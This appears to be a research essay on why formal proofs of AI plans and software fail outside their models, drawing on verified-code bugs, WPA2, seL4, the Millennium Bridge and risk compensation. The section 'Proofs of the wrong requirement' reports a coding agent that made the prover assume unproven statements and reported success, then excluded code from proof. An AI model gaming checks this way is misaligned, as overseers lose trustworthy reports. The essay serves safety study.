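Omitting variables from an objective need not be disastrous. One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and, if attributes can't go below zero, with nothing for the other two. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls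 from 20 to 14.1, a loss limited by the floor at zero.

The second theorem applies to worlds where, for any chosen standard, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that standard. For every level of utility, however low, optimization in such a world is guaranteed to push utility below that level if an omitted attribute is allowed to fall far enough. This holds for every optimization method and whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits at least one. The condition on the world is also necessary. Without it, there is some incomplete objective that the robot can pursue forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

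For a verified plan, much depends on how well these assumptions fit:

- **The shared budget.** If an omitted good doesn't compete with anything in the objective, the optimizer gains nothing by reducing it. It may still do damage by accident, but has no systematic reason to.
- **The floor.** If the omitted attribute can't fall very far, neither can utility.
- **Unlimited optimization.** Dalrymple and colleagues require that a safety specification be something a system can satisfy completely, precisely to "relieve optimisation pressure". A planner that accepts the first schedule with every line under its limit has no reason to go further. A planner that looks for the *cheapest* safe schedule is optimizing again, and the theorem's logic applies to its cost objective.
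- **Freedom to change what is omitted.** If the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, gains by its own measure are real gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard it is to impose this for a large and unknown set of attributes.
- **A fixed objective.** People can also update the objective as they go. Each step then improves matters if the objective contains the attributes people currently care about most, relative to their cost in resources, if the robot wastes nothing, and if it changes the world slowly compared with how often people respond.

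The theorem describes where unlimited optimization leads, but not how quickly. In the recommender example, utility rises at first and falls only later. A system that optimizes moderately might stop while it is still doing good, but the theorem gives no way to find that stopping point.

### The danger law for rules that tests miss

A planner can also exploit a gap in the world model itself. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured this for world models that a language model writes as programs. An automatic test accepts a program if it reproduces every step of N random trial runs, and a planner then uses it to choose actions. The expected loss follows what Aguilar Martín calls the danger law:

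danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

Here r is the probability that a random trial run involves the rule the program lacks, so (1 − r)ᴺ is the probability that all N runs miss it. The play cost is the share of the achievable gain over random behavior that the planner loses by relying on the program. It is 0 when the planner loses nothing and 1 when the planner does no better than random actions.

In the simplest experiment, a cart on a track can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall that the program omits blocks the way to the right. A planner with the correct model goes left and earns 17.77 on average. With the wall at position 8, a planner that doesn't know about it earns about 0.02. It drives into the wall in every episode and stays there, because at each step the program predicts that the cart is about to roll through. Moving the wall farther away makes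 random runs less likely to find it, but barely changes the play cost:

| Wall position | Chance that a random run hits the wall | Danger after 40 test runs | Danger after 80 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.003 | 0.000009 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

A tester would need about 400 runs with the wall at 8, and about 1,900 with the wall at 10, to reduce the chance of missing the wall to 1 percent. The formula's probability term is exact if the runs are independent. In 300 repetitions of the 40-run test, the flawed program passed 66.7 percent of the time, close to the predicted 66.2 percent.

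The dangerous errors were rare and abrupt, so a stricter test that demanded more decimal places wouldn't have helped. The program is exactly right everywhere except at the wall. By contrast, a program that doubled the cart's drag failed the test every time, though it would have done no harm if it had passed.

GPT-5.4 and its smaller version then wrote the programs from a description that left out the wall. In 20 separate samples of trial runs that happened to miss the wall, all 20 programs passed and the planner got stuck every time. When the runs included contact with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the omitted feature was an area of a plane, such as a disc in which a moving object freezes, they recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts.

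Stronger models may well infer such regions from the evidence. But no model can learn a rule from a sample that contains no evidence of it, though it might guess the rule from general knowledge. A second, independent set of test runs helps only by increasing N. Of 650 programs that scored perfectly on the runs they were built from, 40 failed on new runs.

The test does offer a certificate, but it relies on smoothness. If neither the world nor the program ever changes its output by more than L times a change in its input, a large error can't be confined to a tiny region. It must shrink gradually with distance, so random runs are more likely to encounter it. For the cart, if L is at most 5.77, passing the test rules out, with high probability, an error as large as the one at the wall. However, the cart's speed drops to zero on contact with the wall, and no finite L describes that. The certified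 region also contained only 1.9 percent of the situations about which the misled planner consulted the program, because it covers the places that random runs visit, and the program's false predictions of good outcomes beyond the wall led the planner elsewhere.

More generally, the loss, as a fraction of the possible range of returns, is at most the probability that the planner ever consults the program about a situation where the program is wrong. A different planning method, whose simulated routes crossed the boundary less often, had no measurable loss on the same tasks. That result owed more to luck than to the method being safe, because a search that misses rewards that exist only in the program can also miss real ones.

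The walls in these toy worlds don't react to a plan as customers do, but the mismatch between tested and planned situations also applies to omitted human responses. If no past schedule came with a public proof of safety, historical data have r = 0 for people's responses to such a proof, and (1 − r)ᴺ is 1 for every N.

### Which assumptions give a finite bound

| What someone must know | Finite bound | When it gives none |
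|---|---|---|
| The loop gain is at most k, below 1 | First response ÷ (1 − k) | k may reach 1, or a component has infinite gain |
| The model's error per step is at most ε under the actual plan | Hε on the change in a modeled event's probability | Hε reaches 1, or the harm is outside the model |
| Both links of a causal chain have caps | The product of the caps | Either link has no cap |
| The outcome has physical limits | The worst value within them | The harm has no natural limit |
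| The planner consults the model where it is wrong with probability at most q | q × the range of returns | q is unknown, or the return ignores the harm |

Every number in the first column describes the world outside the model, so the verifier can't supply any of them. Only the caps on a causal chain and the physical limits apply directly to harm outside the model, and both require someone to have already thought of that harm. No matter how wide its margin, the proof implies no finite bound on the effect of a variable that nobody has named.

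## Verified code and designs that failed outside their models

Engineers have been proving properties of working software for about twenty years, long enough to see how verified programs fail. Some failures are *specification faults*, in which the formal requirement is wrong or too weak and the program would be wrong in any surroundings. Others happen because the hardware, the network, other programs or people behave in ways the model leaves out, and a better world model helps only with these.

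### Proofs of the wrong requirement

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada suited to automatic proof. The agents (GPT-5.5 at first, then Claude Opus 4.8) wrote nearly all the code, the formal requirements and the hints the prover needed, while a human supervisor directed them and reviewed the results. They produced about 78,000 lines of encryption routines and communication software. The prover confirmed all 49,280 proof obligations, the separate statements it breaks its task into.

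The software still contained serious mistakes. When two computers connect over SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, each one calculates encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values. In a test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't depend on that order, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent's program had been tested only against a copy of itself, both sides would have computed the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

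The other mistake was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest size. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct values, exposed the error only when Philipp's checks included the larger sizes.

For both programs, the proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Nobody had stated the correct order of the SSH values or the correct number of bits as a requirement, so the prover didn't check either one. Modeling the network or the processor in more detail wouldn't have helped. Comparison with something other people had written from the same standard revealed both errors.

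Human review caught a third problem. Early in the project, an agent that couldn't prove some statements told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places. Excluding code is harder to ban because it has legitimate uses.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verified code is wrong on short programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, the program and the proof, and the researchers ran each program on hidden tests. Of 1,080 fully verified solutions to one set of problems, 124 failed (11.5 percent). In a second set, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 percent).

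Such problems have almost no surroundings to model, since the program takes an input and returns an answer. A weak specification is an obvious possible cause of the failures. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it. But the failures could also come from translating the proved program into another language or from mistakes in the tests, and Vempaty and colleagues don't claim to know how many failures each cause produced.

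A correct program can have a weak specification too. Of the 1,316 solutions in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed a stricter set of checks, including one that the specification rejects wrong answers. In a different pipeline, based on an earlier published method, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the solutions to a standard benchmark, but 94.7 percent of the accepted solutions did not formally specify what the program should return. The verifier still checked some properties, such as that the program terminates.

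### Assumptions about networks and other programs

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to stay consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16:

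| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
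| Verified protocol code | 0 | |

The Chapar bug shows how a correct algorithm can fail because of a false assumption. If the network duplicated an old update, a server would apply it again and overwrite a newer value. Another user could then see a reply without the request it answered.

The IronFleet bug is a fault in the specification. IronFleet's code carried out each request only once, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove that feature. The developers disagreed that this was a bug, because they had never understood their specification to guarantee that each request would be carried out only once.

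Networks duplicate packets whatever a program does, so the Chapar bug resembles the heat wave in the grid example more than the miners' response to prices. Three bugs in Verdi come closer to an omitted variable. When one server fell behind the others, another could crash because its messages outgrew the limits of the network software, or because it ran out of stack memory, which keeps track of unfinished function calls. The proof didn't mention either limit, and the program itself used up the space. Verdi's proof covered whether the server's answers are correct, not whether it keeps giving them, so the proved statement remained true after the crash, which was an outside harm to anyone who needed the data.

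Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between verified and unverified software. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for that boundary that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

The same difficulty affects proofs by AI agents on a much larger scale. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem presented OSS-Verify, in which an agent proves that open-source libraries don't crash. To avoid writing specifications by hand, they reused the libraries' *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that call a library in a fixed way and feed it random data. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-QED* that each proof therefore covers only the way its harness uses the library.

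They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads only once, and an agent can prove that this never causes a crash for any input up to 64 megabytes. But suppose another program, following all the library's rules, opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more. Only 24 bytes remain, but the library mistakenly compares the request with the full 64, accepts it, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data.

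Lim and colleagues propose an explicit environment specification. An AI agent reads the library's code and documentation and extracts the rules for using it, such as "read only after opening and before closing". It then writes a new harness that turns its input into any sequence of calls that obeys the rules. This applies nondeterminism to other software, because the proof must hold for every sequence of calls the rules allow the calling program to make. Across 29 libraries, the new harnesses called 89.3 percent of the available functions on average, compared with 22.1 percent for the old ones.

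Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses safe. This is harder than checking one fixed sequence step by step, because a proof about every legal sequence must describe all the states the library can reach. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge, and ordinary testing with them has already uncovered new bugs.

### Two Wi-Fi proofs and the gap between them

The WPA2 protocol protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s. A device and a router first agree on a secret key through a handshake, and a second protocol then uses the key to encrypt data. In 2005, researchers published proofs that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. The usual encryption protocol also had a security proof. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read the traffic.

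The encryption is secure only if a counter never repeats a value under the same key. The model of the handshake stopped once the two sides agreed on a key and did not include the device starting to use it. In practice, a device could receive one of the handshake messages a second time, reinstall the same key and reset the counter. The handshake therefore changed a counter that its model omitted and that the encryption proof assumed would not repeat. Radio interference alone can occasionally cause the same reset.

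The 2005 proofs remained true, since the key stayed secret and nobody impersonated the router in the handshake, yet strangers could read people's messages. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green comments on the earlier analysis that "definitions really, really matter" in formal analysis.

The standards body relied on informal reasoning to repair the protocol, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around its countermeasure. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode that affects security, though it looks irrelevant. They proved that, with certain later countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. They had to know about the attack, or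 at least its mechanism, to decide what the model should include.

### Secrets that leak through timing

Most proofs about a program's output also ignore how long the program takes to run. An encryption routine might always return the right answer but take slightly longer for some keys than for others, so someone who times it can learn about the key. A proof of functional correctness cannot reveal such a leak. Philipp used two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for timing that depends on secret data, and turned the results into a pass-or-fail check that the agents had to satisfy. Like any tests, these can miss a leak.

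The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code implements its specification and that the kernel enforces a form of noninterference, meaning one program can't get information about another's secrets unless the security policy allows it. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model captures every information channel, and "we know this not to be the case". The proof covers storage inside the kernel but excludes timing channels. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) states more generally that the proof doesn't rule out channels through parts of the machine that aren't visible to the kernel.

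One such part is the cache, a small, fast memory in which a processor keeps recently used data. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains how the cache can carry a message between programs that share no memory. One program reads a lot of its own data, which pushes a second program's data out of the cache. The second program then runs more slowly and can measure the delay. By varying how much it reads, the first program can send a secret one bit at a time. Each step is an ordinary memory access that the kernel permits.

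Adding the cache to the model isn't enough, because the stronger claim would be false on most processors. The kernel needs to divide up the larger caches, clear the smaller ones whenever it switches between programs, and wait until a fixed time to start the next program, but many processors have no instruction that clears all the relevant parts. Sison's group and ETH Zürich now have an experimental processor with the missing features, which make a proof about timing practical. The proofs for it were still in progress in 2026.

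### Walkers on the Millennium Bridge

People can be the omitted variable in a physical design. London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension bridge for pedestrians, opened on June 10, 2000. Nobody had formally verified the design, but the engineers' calculations served as its world model. The vertical movement stayed within the predicted limits, but when crowds crossed, the deck swayed sideways so much that people held on to the railings. The bridge closed two days later.

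Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, describe the cause in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. A random coincidence of footsteps makes the deck move slightly. Walkers adjust their step to the movement, and their feet then push the deck further in the direction in which it is already going. In tests with crowds, Arup found that the average sideways force F from each person was proportional to the sideways speed V of the deck:

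F = K × V, where K is a constant.

Damping, the friction that makes a swaying structure come to rest, is also proportional to speed but acts in the opposite direction. Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* gives the consequence. If c is the damping of the empty bridge and N₀ the number of walkers who cancel it completely, then with N walkers the remaining damping is

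c × (1 − N/N₀).

In Arup's test on the northern span, N₀ was about 160 people. Up to 2,000 had been on the whole bridge at once on opening day.

This is a feedback effect with a loop gain of N/N₀. A small rhythmic push at the bridge's natural frequency sways it 1/(1 − N/N₀) times as far as it would the empty bridge, so 80 walkers double the sway and 152 multiply it by 20. Above 160 walkers, the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. A trial with 100 people would have looked reassuring, and Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds does not show how it will behave above the critical number.

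Researchers still disagree about what the walkers do. Arup said they fall into step with the bridge. A 2021 paper, *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, calls the evidence for this scant and cites an estimate that only 20 percent of the crowd walked in time with the motion. The repair depends less on the explanation than on the measured force, which determines how much damping the bridge needs.

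Arup considered stiffening the bridge, but the central span would have had to be roughly ten times as stiff. Instead, the engineers installed 37 viscous dampers, which work somewhat like a car's shock absorbers. According to AISC (2002), the design raised the damping from about 0.5 percent to about 20 percent of the critical level, at which a structure returns to rest without swinging back and forth. Since N₀ is proportional to the damping, this allows about 40 times as many walkers. The design assumes two people per square meter, more than the peak on opening day. In denser crowds, people have trouble walking and push less, which limits the crowd's total force.

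The effect was already known in 2000. Demonstrators had set a large road bridge in Auckland swaying in 1975, and someone had filmed it. A few publications described the effect, but none measured the force, so designers had no figure to use in their calculations.

### How reliable the verified parts are

Verified components have a very good record within the limits of what was proved. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none, although such bugs are common even in mature unverified distributed systems. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that verifying more of a system's components removes real bugs.

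The strongest evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in it can break a program that was correct as written. (Philipp's agents relied on an ordinary compiler, so their proofs don't cover the final machine code.)

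In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They also found a few errors in parts of CompCert that its proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed these, the researchers used about six years of processor time without finding a program that CompCert translated wrongly. They found such programs for every other compiler they tested.

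One early error came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, an unverified program that handles the compiler's output, rejected them.

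## How operators and users behave around systems they trust

A good safety record can change how people work. *Risk compensation* means taking less care, or more risk, because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. *Automation complacency* means watching a machine less closely because it usually works. People who leave a task to a machine for long enough can also lose the skill to do it themselves.

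In the grid example, control room staff who check the flows less often after months of proved schedules have become complacent. If their managers also start running lines at 98 percent of the limit instead of 90 because the schedules come with proofs, that is risk compensation. The managers get cheaper power in return and may have weighed the risk. The staff didn't decide to check less often, and their inattention does no damage until a plant fails or the software goes down.

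### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard cuts the risk of each use by a fraction r, and people respond in ways that multiply the risk by m, because they use the system more or take less care. Compared with the risk before, the net risk is

(1 − r) × m.

Suppose verified schedules prevent 80 percent of dangerous overloads, so r is 0.8. If inattentive staff let each remaining overload last three times as long, m is 3 and the net risk is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the lines spend 40 percent less time overloaded than they did without proofs. If each remaining overload lasts six times as long, the net risk is 1.2, and the lines spend 20 percent more time overloaded.

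The benefit disappears when m reaches 1/(1 − r), which is 5 in this example. The threshold is lower for weaker safeguards. The Flemish road safety research center Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) asks whether airbags that reduce the risk of injury in a crash by 25 percent would also reduce deaths by 25 percent. If drivers responded by having a third more crashes of the same severity, the airbags would have no net benefit.

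The net risk can differ from person to person. A seat belt protects a driver but not a pedestrian, for whom r is 0 and the net risk is m. If belts make drivers careless, pedestrians are worse off even when drivers are much safer, so economists look for risk compensation in the deaths of people outside the car. The value of r is also 0 for outside harms, so if a proof persuades people to use an AI system twice as much, those harms may double.

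### Risk compensation on the road

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) compared actual deaths with his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that the rules led to more accidents but milder ones, so just as many drivers died.

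Such a result is only as reliable as the estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and other researchers reached different conclusions. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, points to studies in which seat belts and federal standards substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

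Seat belt laws later provided a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which would distort a simple comparison of belt use with deaths, so they used only the changes in belt use predicted from the laws. Use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where they needed another reason to stop the car. Each additional point saved an estimated 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not rise significantly.

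Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. They found that the stricter laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Most of their estimates of the effect on deaths outside cars were close to zero. The main exceptions came from analyses that gave populous states more weight. In three of four such analyses, deaths outside cars were significantly higher after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter one. Compensation was therefore small on average, but the data don't rule it out everywhere.

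The best-known evidence for complete compensation comes from a study of taxi drivers in Munich. Researchers randomly assigned the drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had different kinds of crashes, but about the same number overall. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including inattention among drivers who felt safer.

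Because assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of national trends, but it doesn't prove that drivers compensated fully. An earlier analysis predicted that equipping every German car with anti-lock brakes would prevent only 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes, and a benefit that small is hard to detect in a single fleet. Some drivers may also fail to use the brakes properly. In Britain, the transport research organization TRL found more accidents among older people driving cars with them, and suggested that something about the brakes' design kept many drivers from benefiting.

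Professional racing is a clearer case of drivers offsetting safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that making Formula One cars safer between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless in response.

The traffic safety researcher James Hedlund suggested in 2000 that people compensate more for a safeguard when they notice it, when it affects them personally, when they can gain by changing their behavior and when they are free to do so. A racing driver meets all four conditions. A commuter who wears a belt because the law requires it soon stops noticing it and gains little by driving faster. By these criteria, a grid company is more like the racing driver if it knows its schedules are proved safe and can save money by running its lines closer to their limits.

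### Complacency and lost skill

In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on how people monitor automated systems, much of it from simulated cockpits. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts are prone to it too, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. In some of the experiments, people missed more failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. This is worrying for verified outputs, because a good verifier makes reliability more constant.

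Software developers now face a similar monitoring task when they review code with AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with deliberately planted problems, some without help and others starting from a review by ChatGPT Plus. Those who started from the AI's review kept an average of 89 percent of the issues it had raised and looked mostly at the places it had pointed to. Both groups found similar numbers of serious bugs, so the experiment shows that the AI's review shifted developers' attention but not that it reduced safety.

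A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) warns that reviewers may tell themselves that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

Developers' own reports suggest that many check AI-written code only partly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of such code before running it, and 99 percent had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. People who read more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). But the survey didn't measure how carefully the same people read code from human colleagues, so it can't show that AI made them careless. *Waypoint* (2026) summarizes more direct evidence from an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security flaws, yet rated their code as more secure.

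Many developers also worry about losing their skills. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' writing, some expect a feedback loop in which the pressure of reviewing large amounts of AI code leads to shallower reviews, which in turn make people worse reviewers. These are opinions, and the best measurements of lost skill come from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system for spotting bowel polyps. After its introduction, the AI was on for some examinations and off for others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma,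 a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods without a control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that AI causes clinicians to lose skill.

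A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. The seven less experienced ones found one in 31.9 percent of patients before and 36.3 percent after. Neither change was significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

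Both results could be right, because the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size and the Norwegians counted only larger polyps. A tendency to overlook small growths would therefore appear only in the Polish data. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed in Poland, which fits this explanation. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change.

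Even if the Polish decline is real, AI could still improve detection overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with the AI on and lost 6.0 with it off, its overall detection would rise as long as it used the AI in more than about 43 percent of examinations. The people most at risk from a loss of skill are those whose doctor or grid operator has to work when the system is unavailable.

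### Whether a "formally verified" label changes reliance

Few experiments have tested how proofs about a system affect the people who use it. *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* (2021) reported that no experiments had tested whether people use and adopt verified software.

The most direct test since then is by Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Some participants read that the adviser was an AI whose correct functioning had been formally proven. Others read about an AI with a certificate from a well-known German testing agency, an AI with no such assurance, or a certified human.

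| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Mean investment | Median investment | Self-rated understanding of the adviser (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.25 |

Participants' trust and the amount they invested did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers. But the amounts varied so much that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. From the published figures, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the "verified" label runs from €3,200 less to €11,900 more invested. The money was also imaginary, and people may behave differently with their own.

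The label's one significant effect was to make people feel they understood the adviser better, compared with people who got no assurance. The study material hardly explained what a proof is, and the questionnaire measured how confident people were in their understanding rather than whether it was correct.

Results affected participants' trust far more than the label did. At the end, half of them learned that the adviser had earned 10 percent a year and half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain, even though the text also attributed the outcome to the market. This suggests that a long run of uneventful days may make grid operators relax more than the certificate attached to each schedule does.

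People say they want proofs, but part of this enthusiasm probably reflects a liking for anything that sounds reassuring. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) surveyed 200 people for *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, and 86.5 percent agreed they would be more willing to use a password manager if it were "mathematically correct". In the same survey, 76.5 percent said the same about certification by an organization the researchers had made up.

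In their pilot study, ten people tried a password manager that marked certain features with a green "formally verified" icon. Three made the more worrying mistake of concluding that the whole product was verified, and one explained that they thought so because the icon appeared in several places. An operator who made the same mistake with a power schedule would take a proof about line limits as a guarantee about everything the schedule affects.

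Studies of other labels found similarly mixed effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that quality seals generally didn't increase trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification the most, although they understood seals for it the least. For *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't change how people judged specific situations, but it led them to regard the AI as more benevolent.

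None of these experiments measured whether people check a proved output less carefully, which is what matters most in a control room. Their participants were also members of the public, who had no duty to monitor anything. Complacency around proofs is therefore an inference from the older research on reliable machines, and the size of the effect is unknown.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

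People check more when checking is easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treated overreliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Participants engaged more with a task when verifying the AI's answer took less effort or when more was at stake. A control room could apply this by displaying the 540 MW of demand assumed in the proof next to the metered demand, so that staff could see at a glance when the guarantee no longer applies.

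Explaining the AI's answer is a less reliable remedy. According to *Waypoint*, explanations make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, but showing sources can help people judge when to trust the AI.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that people also rely less on an AI if they have to work on a problem before seeing its answer. This takes effort, but saving effort is often why people wanted the AI. The same paper describes mixed results for displays of uncertainty. Marking likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them, but in one study, highlighting words based on the probabilities a model had assigned them didn't change what programmers did.

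A warning can also change people's opinions without changing their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them, with either no label or one of three warnings. The two warnings that mentioned flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A notice that a schedule's proof has limits might likewise make operators more skeptical without making them look at the screens.

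Carmakers have tried monitoring drivers' attention directly. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer and control speed but need the driver to watch the road, so the car gives escalating reminders to drivers who seem inattentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reported on a small group of drivers who used Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also learned how the reminders worked and did other things between them.

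## How true messages and honest forecasts change the world

Control room staff who relax because tomorrow's schedule comes with a proof are reacting to a true statement. Many AI outputs, such as answers, news summaries and forecasts, consist only of statements. A natural safety specification for these is that every statement be true, which a verifier could in principle check against records, measurements or a formal model. Such a check tests only whether a message matches its subject, so it doesn't limit what people do after reading the message.

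### Beliefs as side effects

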